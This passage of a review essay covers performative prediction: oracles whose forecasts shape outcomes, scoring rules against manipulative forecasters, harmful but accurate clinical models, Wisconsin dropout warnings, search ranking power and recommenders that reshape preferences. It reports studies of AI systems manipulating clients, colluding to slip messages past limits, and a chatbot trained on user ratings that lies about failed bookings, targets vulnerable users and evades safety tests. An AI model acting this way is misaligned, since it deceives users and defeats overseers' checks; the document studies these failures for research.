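where o is the answer, F is the quantity in question, and I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise. The system can't raise its score by influencing readers, because whenever it has readers its score is zero. Its best answer is therefore what would happen if nobody read it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the same argument as a causal diagram, in which no arrow leads from the actual world to the reward.

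Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. A company earned its basic profit unless investors saw the prediction, in which case it earned 70 per cent of its basic profit plus 60 per cent of the prediction. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones. For a company with a basic profit of 6, the network learned to predict 6, and publishing that prediction raised the profit to 7.8. A published forecast of 10.5 would have been correct.

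A forecast of what will happen if nobody acts on it may suit someone who wants a warning, though it doesn't suit an investor. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions. A health ministry, for example, wants to know how many people will fall ill if it does nothing, so that it can act to reduce that number.

The method also restricts which questions one can ask, because someone has to be able to score the hidden answers. To ask whether a treatment will work, a hospital must be ready to test the treatment even when it hasn't seen the answer. It also can't put the same question to a second system whenever the first answer is hidden, because the first system would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's answer. The method also yields few scored examples. If one answer in a hundred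 is hidden, a million forecasts provide 10,000, and none of them shows how people respond to a forecast they have read. The 2021 paper describes a variant in which answers go unread only in the model the system uses for planning. This avoids hiding real answers, but presumably the system then needs an accurate model of a world in which no one reads its answers.

### Forecasts for each possible action

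When a forecast affects the outcome only because someone acts on it, the client can ask what will happen under each action. No single forecast could be accurate for some of the school's students, because the forecast decided whether they got a tutor. If the school asks for one forecast with a tutor and one without, the answers are 0.85 and 0.65, and both are correct whatever the school decides. Boeken and colleagues show that someone who knows only which variables affect which can be sure that a correct forecast exists only if the outcome no longer depends on the forecast once the action is known. This condition would fail at the school if students heard their forecasts and lost heart. It also fails at the clinic, where patients react directly to the forecast.

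Even when the condition holds, the forecaster may gain by influencing which action the client takes. Hudson repeats an example from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm. Action A succeeds half the time and action B a quarter of the time, and the client takes whichever has the better forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the client chooses A and she expects a logarithmic score of −0.69. If she instead claims that A succeeds only 20 per cent of the time, the client chooses B, whose outcome is easier to predict, and she expects a better score of −0.56. The client never tries A, so the false forecast is never tested. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this when the client always takes the action that looks best.

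The client can avoid this result by sometimes choosing at random among all the actions, including terrible ones, so that any forecast might be tested. Or she can pay the forecaster according to how good the outcome is, which gives them a common interest but requires her to put a value on every outcome. Such payments reward good decisions but may still let the forecaster misstate the probabilities. Boeken and colleagues prove that adding a suitably scaled proper score fixes this problem, provided the forecasts meet their condition.

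### Setting forecasters against each other

Hudson's own solution is to ask two or more forecasters and score them against each other. With two, each receives her own proper score minus the other's:

S₁ = s(p₁, q) − s(p₂, q)

Here q is the true probability under the action the client takes. If the forecasts agree and the client switches to an action whose outcome is easier to predict, both forecasters' scores rise by the same amount. The difference between the scores stays at zero, so neither forecaster gains by making the world more predictable.

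The main theorem assumes that the client takes the most favourable forecast for each action and then chooses the action that looks best. Suppose both forecasters claim that A succeeds 20 per cent of the time. The client chooses B, and each scores zero. If one of them now states the true figure of 50 per cent, the client chooses A, and the honest forecaster beats her rival by 0.22 on average. Exaggerating also fails, because a forecaster who claims that B succeeds 90 per cent of the time leads the client to choose B and loses to a rival who says 25 per cent. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the client takes the action she would prefer if she knew the truth, and the forecasts for that action are honest. A second theorem shows that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this, so an incentive to be honest about actions is unlikely to arise by accident.

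The proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. Forecasts for actions that the client doesn't take can still be somewhat wrong, since nothing tests them. The list of actions must also be detailed enough. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for forecasts about several restaurants but not about each dish. A forecaster can then push the professor towards ordering something cheap by predicting that the meal will disappoint.

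Hudson tested the idea on neural networks that forecast the results of eight possible actions for a simulated client. Training accounted for how the forecasts changed the client's choice. Networks trained on an ordinary score became very accurate about the actions the client took. But their accuracy across all eight actions improved at first and then got much worse, and the client stopped benefiting. Under zero-sum scoring, accuracy and the client's benefit both kept rising. In a second experiment, zero-sum scoring between two differing forecasts from the same network reduced manipulation the network had already learned, and did so faster than training that ignored the forecasts' influence. Both experiments used an artificial client with a short list of actions.

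Collusion is a harder problem. Two forecasters who both say 20 per cent for A each score zero, just as they would if both were honest. If they had some other reason to want B, lying would not lower their scores, and only the chance that one might betray the other would discourage it. Copies of the same model may be less likely to betray each other. Armstrong and O'Rourke raise a similar worry about systems limited to very short answers. If a client judges any five-bit message to be safe and asks two systems for five bits each, together they can send her a ten-bit message that she would not have allowed from either one.

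## What has been measured in medicine, schools and online search

Hospitals, schools and search engines act on predictions about millions of people. Researchers have estimated how much the predictions or rankings used by schools and search engines change what people do. The main result for hospitals is a proof about what their records would look like if a model were harming patients.

### A model that harms patients and still looks accurate

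Hospitals often decide whether to adopt a model by checking its discrimination, meaning how well it separates patients who will have an outcome from those who won't. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) proved that a model's AUC can rise after a hospital starts using it even though it makes patients worse off.

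In a hypothetical example, a cancer centre gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage disease. The treatment has serious side effects, so the centre decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours are the ones that respond to radiotherapy.

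The paper gives no figures for this example, so these are invented. Of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive six months with or without treatment. Of 100 with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive six months with treatment and 20 without. The model learns from records from when everyone was treated, so it forecasts a survival probability of 0.6 for the slow group and 0.4 for the fast group. The centre then treats only patients with a forecast above 0.5, so 20 more patients in the fast group die within six months.

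With only two possible scores, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors with the higher score and the share of deaths with the lower score. Before the change, both shares were 60 out of 100, so the AUC was 0.60. Afterwards they are 60 out of 80 and 80 out of 120, and the AUC is 0.71. The AUC rose because withdrawing the treatment widened the gap in survival between the higher-score and lower-score groups.

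Doctors do ration treatment by forecast. For example, they use the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer to avoid over-treating patients with a poor outlook. If a treatment never lowers anyone's chance of survival, giving it only to patients with good forecasts can't reduce the model's AUC. This is true however accurate the model was on the old records, so a good result in a validation study doesn't rule out harm.

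The AUC can also fall because a model is helping patients. Suppose a clinic starts giving a drug to people whom a model rates at high risk of a heart attack. Of 100 high-risk patients, 40 would have an attack without the drug and 20 have one with it. Of 100 low-risk patients, 20 have one either way. (These numbers are also invented.) Using the model has prevented 20 heart attacks, but its AUC has dropped from 0.62 to 0.50 because both groups now have the same risk, and a clinic that relied on the AUC would switch the model off.

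Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out what a change in AUC means in each case:

| Who gets treatment under the model | Who got it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a high risk of a bad outcome | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a high risk of a bad outcome | Everybody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good chance of a good outcome | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
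| Patients with a good chance of a good outcome | Everybody | Harm | Benefit |

The table is valid only if the model sorts patients into two kinds, the mix of patients stays the same, and the hospital previously treated everybody or nobody. Few hospitals meet all three conditions. But the table still shows that a hospital can't interpret a change in AUC without knowing how it treated patients before.

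### Calibrated before and after

A check of calibration would have exposed the problem at the cancer centre, since the model forecast 0.4 for patients who now survive only 20 per cent of the time. The paper's second result concerns models that pass this check twice, on the old records and again after deployment. Write π₀(x) for the old treatment rule and π(x) for the new one, each equal to 1 if patients of kind x get the treatment and 0 if they don't. The change in their survival rate is

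(π(x) − π₀(x)) × (survival rate with treatment − survival rate without)

If the model was calibrated on the old records and is still calibrated now, its forecast for each kind of patient equals both their old survival rate and their new one. The two rates are then equal, so the product above is zero. Either these patients get the same treatment as before, or the treatment makes no difference to their survival. Such a model has been useless for deciding on treatment, though it might still help a family to plan.

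The medical result applies only to models that are calibrated both on outcomes from before anyone used them and on outcomes afterwards. It is therefore compatible with Perdomo's coin-tossing forecaster, which had almost complete influence over people but was calibrated only on outcomes that its own forecasts had brought about.

The proof also works only if each kind of patient has a different forecast. Suppose two kinds of patient both have a forecast survival rate of 50 per cent, and a new treatment raises survival to 70 per cent in one and lowers it to 30 per cent in the other. If the two groups are the same size, average survival is still 50 per cent, so the model is still calibrated even though the treatment has changed the outlook for every patient. A hospital with a complicated model could easily have groups like these.

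Retraining would hide the cancer centre's mistake. A new model trained on the latest records would forecast 0.6 and 0.2, both correct. The centre would keep withholding radiotherapy from the same patients, so the new records would include no fast-growing tumours treated with it. The model would be performatively stable, and its forecasts would pass every check.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticise American and European drug regulators on these grounds. The US Food and Drug Administration, in principles published in 2021 and 2023, and the European Medicines Agency, in a paper, call for monitoring models after deployment, but they focus mainly on predictive performance. The researchers want hospitals to track treatments and patients' outcomes as well. That seems right, since the model's AUC at the cancer centre improved while the number of patients who survived fell from 100 to 80.

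### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran a Dropout Early Warning System for its public schools. Every year the system estimated each middle-school student's chance of graduating from high school on time, using more than 40 features, including test scores, race, family income and school size. It labelled each student low, moderate or high risk. School counsellors mainly used the labels to decide which new ninth-graders to look at first.

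A high-risk label is meant to get a student help that makes the prediction wrong. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined whether this happened, using records of about 215,000 students. The system ranked students well by risk: about 97 per cent of the low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83 per cent of the moderate-risk students and fewer than 70 per cent of the high-risk ones. Its AUC was 0.80, down from 0.86 in an early assessment. The drop could mean that the help worked, as with the heart-attack drug, or that the early figure was too optimistic.

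The scores were also too low. White students with a score of about 0.35 graduated 80 per cent of the time, as did non-White students with a score of about 0.6. A school that worked up the list from the lowest score would therefore reach White students before non-White students who were equally at risk. Successful help would also make the scores look too low in hindsight, but only an extraordinarily large effect would raise the graduation rate from 35 to 80 per cent.

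To isolate the effect of a label, the researchers used the system's cutoff. For nearly every student, the system added and subtracted a margin of about 0.03 from the score and compared the results with 0.785. If the upper figure was below 0.785, the student was high risk. If the lower figure was above it, the student was low risk, and anyone in between was moderate risk. A student with a score of 0.754 therefore got a high-risk label and one with 0.756 a moderate one, which allowed the same regression discontinuity design as the clinic's "likely" and "unlikely" forecasts. With u for the upper figure, the researchers fitted

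Y = α + τ·1[u < 0.785] + β(u − 0.785)·1[u < 0.785] + γ(u − 0.785)

Here Y is 1 if the student graduated on time and 0 otherwise, and 1[u < 0.785] is 1 for students with the high-risk label. The terms with β and γ let the graduation rate vary smoothly with the score on each side of the cutoff. τ is the jump in that rate at the cutoff, which is the effect of the label.

The analysis included only students within 0.01 of the cutoff, in districts that logged on to the system at least once a year. Moving a student from moderate to high risk raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6), and moving a student from low to moderate risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). An effect of 4.8 points would be large, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one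 at the 85th, but the data are also compatible with no effect. Only 1,888 of the 215,000 students were close enough to the cutoff to count in the first comparison. By a rough calculation, a study would need about four times as many to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 4.8-point effect.

Even a precise estimate of the label's effect wouldn't explain it. The department recommended that schools start with high-risk students, but according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), it didn't prescribe what to do for them, and nobody systematically recorded what schools did. If the label had no effect, the schools may have done nothing or may have done something that didn't work.

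Perdomo and colleagues also doubt that schools needed individual scores. Wisconsin's schools are so segregated that a student's school and district predict graduation almost as well as the full set of features, and five schools account for a tenth of the state's dropouts. The researchers argue that using school and district to decide which students to help would have raised graduation rates at least as much as using individual scores. Perdomo told The Markup (2023), an investigative news site, that this approach would also be easier to act on. The argument may not apply to places with a different geography, such as New York City. In Wisconsin, though, the department could already tell which students were likely to drop out. It knew much less about what would keep them in school, and more accurate scores would not have helped it find out.

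### How much a search engine can move people

A search engine doesn't need a label or a counsellor to influence people, because it can simply change the order of the page. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of how much a firm can change people's behaviour or data by changing its algorithm:

P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

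U is the set of people and F is the set of changes the firm could make. The data on person u are z(u) under the present algorithm and z_f(u) under the change f, and "dist" measures how far apart they are. For each change, the formula averages this distance over everyone in U. "Sup" means the largest of these averages (strictly, the least number that none of them exceeds). Since P is the largest average, measuring the effect of any one change gives a lower bound on P.

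The original clinic now announces 0.6. Let F be all the forecasts it could make, and let the distance be 1 if a patient would act differently under another forecast and 0 otherwise. Announcing 0 would cut attendance by 30 percentage points, and announcing 1 would raise it by 20. Assuming that a higher forecast never keeps anyone away, P is 0.3.

Performative power limits how much a firm can gain by steering. If θ_SL is the model that ordinary training would choose from the data of any earlier deployment, then

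PR(θ_SL) ≤ PR(θ_PO) + 4LP

where L is the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the data. For the clinic L is 1, so the limit is 1.2, which is no use because its squared error can never exceed 1. The real gain from steering was 0.04. But a clinic with a P of 0.005 could gain at most 0.02, and might as well stick to ordinary training. The theory also suggests what keeps P low. In one model, where people change their features to satisfy a firm's rule, competition between just two firms with equally good services can reduce the power of each to zero.

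Hardt and colleagues took their first real estimate from a 2015 study of search advertising by Narayanan and Kalyanam. Search engines score ads and put the higher-scoring ones on top, so the study could compare ads whose scores were almost equal. An ad in the top slot got 0.0048 more clicks per showing than one in the second slot, or roughly one extra click for every 200 showings. The second slot averaged 0.02326 clicks per showing, so moving up increased clicks by about 21 per cent. This large relative increase is small in absolute terms because most people don't click on either ad. A search engine could swap the top two ads for everyone, so P is at least 0.0048, as long as the ads one person sees don't affect what another person clicks on.

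Ordinary search results get far more clicks. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured the effect of their order without Google's cooperation. They wrote an extension for the Chrome browser and recruited 85 people to install it. Whenever a participant searched, the extension hid the page for about 40 milliseconds, picked an arrangement at random and then showed the page. On Google it either left the page alone or made one of six changes:

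- swap the first and second results
- swap the first and third
- swap the second and third
- hide the shopping boxes
- hide the shopping boxes and the ads at the top
- hide both and swap the first and second results

The extension recorded which position people clicked on but not what they searched for. It collected 56,971 clicks over five months. The researchers kept 45,625 of these, nearly all on Google.

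Google's top-ranked result got 43 per cent of clicks in its usual place and 24 per cent when it appeared second, a loss of about 44 per cent of its clicks. When it appeared third, its share was 27 percentage points lower than in first place, so P is at least 0.27 for this group of searches. Ads and shopping boxes made the loss bigger. On pages where Google normally showed a shopping box, ads, boxes and a drop to second place together reduced the top result's clicks by 66 per cent. This figure is less certain because only 3.2 per cent of the clicks came from such pages.

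The combination matters because in 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company 2.42 billion euros for moving rival shopping services down the results while giving its own a prominent box. The EU's highest court upheld the ruling in 2024. The 85 participants were personal contacts of the researchers and don't represent Google's users. But the Commission had found a similar effect in British data for a drop of two places, so the basic result probably isn't limited to this group.

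Whichever result the extension put on top got the most clicks. An engineer who checked any of these rankings against the clicks it produced would conclude that it put the right result first. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that this makes all the rankings nearly performatively stable. Relevance still mattered, since Google's own first choice did better at the top than its replacements. The random swaps were needed to separate the effect of relevance from that of position. They measured people's preference for the top result without a theory of why people have it, and a search engine could exploit the preference without such a theory too.

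### What each kind of test can miss

The cancer centre could have discovered the harm by giving its model to some doctors at random and not to others, then comparing how long their patients lived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider this kind of trial, called cluster-randomised, the best evidence that a model is safe to use. Randomising doctors is better than randomising patients, because a doctor who sees forecasts for half her patients may treat the other half differently too. Comparing the model's forecasts with what happens to patients whose doctors don't have it also shows whether the forecasts would be right if nobody acted on them.

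Randomising doctors instead of patients makes the trial less precise. Suppose 40 doctors treat 50 patients each, and the outcomes of patients with the same doctor have a correlation of 0.05 (invented figures). The 2,000 patients then provide about as much information as 580 patients with uncorrelated outcomes. The trial also compares only doctors who have the model with doctors who don't, so it can't show what a different cutoff or the next retrained version would do.

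Some outcomes, such as high school graduation, take longer than most trials last. In 2014 the US Department of Education ran a trial with 73 schools and about 38,000 students, in which roughly half the schools adopted an early-warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence but no difference in suspensions or low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results. Neither trial lasted the four years a class normally takes to finish high school. A hospital or school that can't run a trial can compare outcomes before and after it adopts a model, but anything else that changed at the same time will distort the comparison.

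Comparing people on either side of a cutoff takes less work because the records already exist, but Wisconsin's estimate for the high-risk label covers only students with scores of about 0.755. If counsellors ignored the labels and used the scores, there would be no jump at the cutoff, even if the scores had a large effect. The comparison can also exaggerate the benefit of a label. If tutoring raised the graduation rate of labelled students by three percentage points, but took up teachers' time and lowered the rate by two points among students just above the cutoff, the estimated gain would be five points.

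Graduation rates also don't measure how a label feels to a student. In The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), Kennise Perry, a former student who thinks her schools probably saw her as high risk, objected that the system labels children without giving them a chance. The Wisconsin study counts discouragement against the label only if it makes a student drop out.

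Experiments that change the order of a page give quick, precise results, but clicks are a narrow outcome, so researchers can add surveys. In *Reranking Social Media Feeds*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) describe an experiment on X with 1,256 participants that measured emotions and hostility towards political opponents. They also explain that a browser extension can't easily promote posts that the platform never sent to the user, and can't show what happens when everybody's feed changes together.

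The same limit applies to the Google experiment. If Google moved a shop down the page for everyone, the shop might buy ads, rewrite its website or go out of business, and its customers might learn to look further down. None of this could happen when only 85 people saw the altered pages.

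## When steering changes what people want

In the example so far, the clinic's patients respond only to the latest forecast, as the basic framework assumes. Real patients also form habits. Someone who started keeping her appointments last year because of a forecast may keep doing so after the forecast changes.

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, allowed for this by replacing the distribution map with a transition map:

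dₜ = Tr(dₜ₋₁; θₜ)

Here dₜ is the data in round t, which depends on the model θₜ now in use and also on dₜ₋₁, the data from the round before. In one of their examples, people move only part of the way towards their full response each time:

dₜ = (1 − δ)dₜ₋₁ + δD(θₜ)

If δ is 1, people have no memory and the basic framework returns.

Suppose δ is 0.5 at the clinic, which has long announced 0.6 and now switches to 1. The patients' full response to a forecast of 1 is 80 per cent attendance, but in the first round attendance rises only halfway from 60 per cent, to 70. The clinic announces 1 again in the second round, and 75 per cent attend. The squared error is 0.30 in the first round and 0.25 in the second, compared with 0.24 before the switch. An engineer who judged the new forecast after two rounds would drop it, even though the error would have fallen to 0.225 in the third round and approached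 0.20 in later ones.

Kehrenberg and colleagues describe the best model in this setting as the one that would have the lowest long-term loss if the institution kept deploying it. By that standard, the clinic should wait.

Memory can also stop retraining from converging. Brown and colleagues give an example in which the next outcome is 1 + εd + εθ, where d is the last outcome and θ the latest forecast. Each round of retraining multiplies the gap between successive forecasts by 2ε, so the forecasts diverge if ε is above 0.5. Without the memory term, they would converge for any ε below 1. But memory isn't always harmful. If the contrary patients, who do the opposite of what they hear, move only halfway each time, retraining reaches the correct forecast of 0.5 after one round. The guarantee that Farina and Perdomo proved for random mixtures of models holds even if people's behaviour depends on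 every model they have faced.

A habit of attending the clinic carries over from one round to the next. The tastes and opinions of people who use a platform every day carry over too, and a system that changes them also changes the standard by which people judge it.

### A reward for clicks

A service that is rewarded for clicks can show people what they already like, or it can change their tastes to something easier to supply. In an invented example, a user sees one post per visit and clicks on half of the posts when they are varied. She clicks on only 30 per cent of angry political posts at first, but after seeing five of them her tastes have changed and she clicks on 80 per cent. Over five visits, varied posts bring an average of 2.5 clicks and angry ones 1.5. The angry posts have the higher average total from the ninth visit on, and over 20 visits they bring 13.5 clicks, compared with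 10 for varied posts.

A service can gain by changing a person's tastes so that their clicks are easier to predict, just as a forecaster scored on accuracy can gain by making people more predictable. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to collect reward: "it changes you in a way that makes you more predictable". Krueger and colleagues point out that the service can get a similar result without changing anyone if it drives away the users whose clicks are hard to predict.

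To find such incentives before anyone builds the system, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw a diagram of what affects what. For the click-driven service it contains this path:

posts → the user's later opinions → clicks

They define an incentive to control a variable X, such as the user's opinions, with a thought experiment. Keep the posts that the service actually shows, but give the user the opinions she would have had after seeing some other posts, d. There is an incentive to control her opinions if, for every best policy the service could follow, some choice of d changes the expected reward:

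E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U]

U is the ordinary reward, and U_{X_d} is the reward when the other posts d affect it only through X. (The full definition also fixes what the service knows when it chooses.) Over 20 visits, the service's best policy is to show angry posts. If the user saw those posts but held the opinions that varied posts would have given her, she would click on 30 per cent of them throughout, so the reward would drop. The service therefore has an incentive to control her opinions.

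Everitt and colleagues prove that some choice of numbers produces an incentive of this kind if and only if the diagram has a path of arrows from the system's decision through X to the reward. The diagram can't show how strong the incentive is.

A designer can keep changes in a user's opinions from affecting the service's reward by replacing actual clicks with the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from her original preferences. In the example, the predicted rate for angry posts stays at 30 per cent however many she has seen. Varied posts therefore earn more over any number of visits, and the service still has a reason to show her things she likes. Nobody can stop posts from affecting opinions, so hers may still change as a side effect, but the service gains nothing from the change.

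Whether the redesign works depends on how the prediction model is trained. If engineers train it on people who have already seen long runs of angry posts, it will predict that 80 per cent of users click on them, and the incentive returns. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict how each post would do on its own, and Carey and colleagues suggest training it on users who each saw only one post. A large service could probably collect such data from a sample of newcomers, although other services will have helped to form their tastes. *Discovering Agents* (2022) objects that the model is usually trained on past user data. A change in how people react to recommendations would then change the predicted clicks, so the path the designer thought she had removed may still be there.

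### Which preferences should count

Even perfect knowledge of a user's original preferences wouldn't settle whether a system ought to serve them. People revise their preferences for good reasons as well as bad ones. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set out the problem formally, as a decision process with five parts:

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

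- S is the set of situations the world can be in.
- Θ is the set of states of mind the person can be in, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A is the set of actions open to the system.
- T gives the probability of each next situation and next state of mind, given the present ones and the action.
- R_θ is the reward that a person in state of mind θ would assign to a step.

An ordinary decision process has one reward function, so "do what earns the most reward" is a complete instruction. Here the same step can be good under one reward function R_θ and bad under another, so a designer has to decide which one to judge the step by.

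In their main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. His present self rates being shown one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further one at +100. Doing nothing is worth 0, and the system plans three steps ahead.

If we score each step by how Bob rates it at the time, showing him conspiracies throughout scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Doing nothing scores 0, so the best policy is to convert him. If we score every step by how Bob would have rated it at the start, the same policy scores −300, and the best policy is to do nothing.

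The initial standard's apparent advantage depends on where Bob starts. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the best policy by that standard is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he lost interest by chance, the best policy would be to draw him back in, whatever he wanted by then. Retraining on his latest preferences may not help, because if the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more conspiracy theories.

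A system that goes by a person's initial preferences can still change them. In a case the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but does nothing about it. By his initial preferences, an assistant should motivate him to start and then keep him writing. But living as a poet makes him averse to it, and he rates each further step at −10. If the assistant keeps him writing, it is satisfying preferences that he lost because of its help.

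Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards:

| Standard | Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Favours making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores the earlier self's objections altogether |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in old preferences or make the later self miserable |
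| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | Can't improve on that course, and may still cause unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, if preferences develop as they would have without the system | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step ahead | Can still favour influence, and makes the system less capable |
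| Privileged reward | One set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every state of mind the person could reach | Often allows only inaction |

Two of these standards resemble common practice. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning add up clicks as they arrive, which is close to real-time reward. Chatbot developers often ask people to compare finished answers, which is close to final reward. The final-reward standard would convert Bob even if the system planned only one step ahead, because Bob after that step rates it at +100.

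Planning only one step ahead is a popular remedy for unwanted influence. It works when influence lowers reward now and raises it later, so it would protect the user with the angry posts. It fails when influence raises reward immediately. Clickbait gets a click today but makes people distrust the service later, so a system has to plan more than one step ahead to avoid it. YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason. But long planning can also encourage unwanted influence. The paper proves, for simple cases in which a person's preferences can change once and never change back, that real-time reward always favours the change if the planning is long enough and the average reward afterwards is higher than the best available without it. The user with the angry posts is such a case, since 0.8 clicks per visit is more than 0.5.

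ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, is the most cautious attempt. A policy π passes only if

E[total R_θ under π] ≥ E[total R_θ under inaction], for every θ in Θ

and no other policy that passes is at least as good for every θ and better for some. A system that followed this standard could still change people, provided that every self they might become agreed that they were no worse off. Bob as he is now objects to conspiracies, so nothing except inaction passes. But suppose the action is giving a child piano lessons, which she hates at first and then comes to love. The numbers could be exactly the same as Bob's, and ParetoUD would forbid the lessons.

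The piano lessons are an invented example, but the paper makes the same general point, that changing the story without changing the mathematics can make bad influence look good. If so, no rule based only on the rewards and probabilities can give the right answer in both cases. More data about people wouldn't help, since the analysis already assumes complete information about every reward function and how each action would change it. Even a planner who could foresee exactly what Bob would become would need a reason from outside the model to prefer one version of him to the other.

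### Training a chatbot on its users' approval

Language models make the question practical, because developers can train them on ratings from the same people they talk to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what this does. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. In each round it talked with users played by other language models, who gave good or bad ratings, and training then made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely. The conversations began from about 128,000 different openings in four settings:

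- In therapy-like chats, users wanted approval for something harmful, such as going back to drugs.
- In booking chats, the model tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see.
- In advice chats, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking.
- In political chats, users' questions revealed their opinions.

Within a few rounds the model had learned to encourage drug use and violence, report failed bookings as successful and agree with extreme political views. In the advice chats it left out the drawbacks of the harmful choice, which made users much more likely to choose it. The researchers had set up the experiment so that users who made that choice enjoyed it at first and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, also became more harmful under the same training.

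In the first tests every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. So the researchers reran the therapy chats with only 2 per cent of users rewarding it, and described those users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in this group and give the others suitable advice. Encouraging an ordinary user earns a bad rating, so the model gets the highest total rating by treating the two groups differently. The targeting also appeared when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

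Such a model is hard to detect. The model that targeted 2 per cent of users scored the same on standard tests for flattery and toxic language as it had before training. A test won't trigger the harmful behaviour if it contains none of the cues that distinguish vulnerable users.

The obvious remedies did less than the researchers expected. Mixing in ordinary safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, hardly reduced the harm in the therapy chats, though it improved scores on standard tests. Having another language model remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking chats, though, the trained model stopped lying about bookings and began to talk users out of them, which the filter caught less easily. For instance, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

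When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. They call this motivated reasoning, after the human habit, and warn that such text may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The result still suggests that an inspector checking the reasoning for ill intent could easily miss the problem.

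These experiments provide limited evidence about changing what people want. The users in the therapy chats already wanted approval, so the model could exploit that preference without creating a new one. The advice chats are closer to a change in preferences, because the model tipped undecided people towards a choice. But Williams and colleagues call that setup unrealistic, and nobody knows how often real users reward bad advice in this way. The conversations also lasted only one or two exchanges, and attempts at up to ten were too unstable to increase the harm. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the slow changes of taste in the angry-posts example.

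The evidence from real people is indirect. Williams and colleagues cite a user study by Wen and colleagues, also from 2024, in which models trained on human ratings learned to mislead their raters about factual answers and computer code. Those models had no prior information about their raters, whereas a chatbot that remembers its users can learn what works on each of them. It seems reasonable to expect that training on users' ratings would find similar weaknesses in real people, at least in a minority. Whether it would also create new weaknesses is unknown.

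### A budget for influence

If influence is unavoidable and no standard for judging it works everywhere, one might limit how much of it a system may have. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose this. They choose a baseline policy π₀ and measure how far a system's policy π moves a person's preferences away from where the baseline would have taken them:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

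Here θₜ is the person's preferences at time t, E is the average over the ways things might go, and d measures distance. A policy is acceptable only if Δ(t) never exceeds a limit δ_max and the sum of Δ(t) over the whole period stays within a budget B.

Education is a good test, because a teacher who leaves pupils' interests exactly as they were has partly failed. Suppose a pupil's interest in mathematics, on a scale from 0 to 1, would develop over three months as follows (the numbers are invented):

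| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tutor | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Human tutor | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| AI tutor | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

Suppose the budget is 0.5. If the baseline is no tutor, the AI tutor uses 0.15 + 0.30 + 0.45 = 0.90 and is unacceptable. An AI tutor that does exactly what the human tutor does uses 0.60 and is also unacceptable. If the baseline is the human tutor, the first AI tutor uses 0.30 and is acceptable.

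Kanwal and Tran foresee this and say that the right comparison in education may be a human tutor. The limit then allows teaching but doesn't distinguish good teaching from bad. A dull AI tutor that brought the pupil's interest to 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35 would also use 0.30. A system that had no influence and left the pupil's interest at 0.20 would use 0.60 and break the limit.

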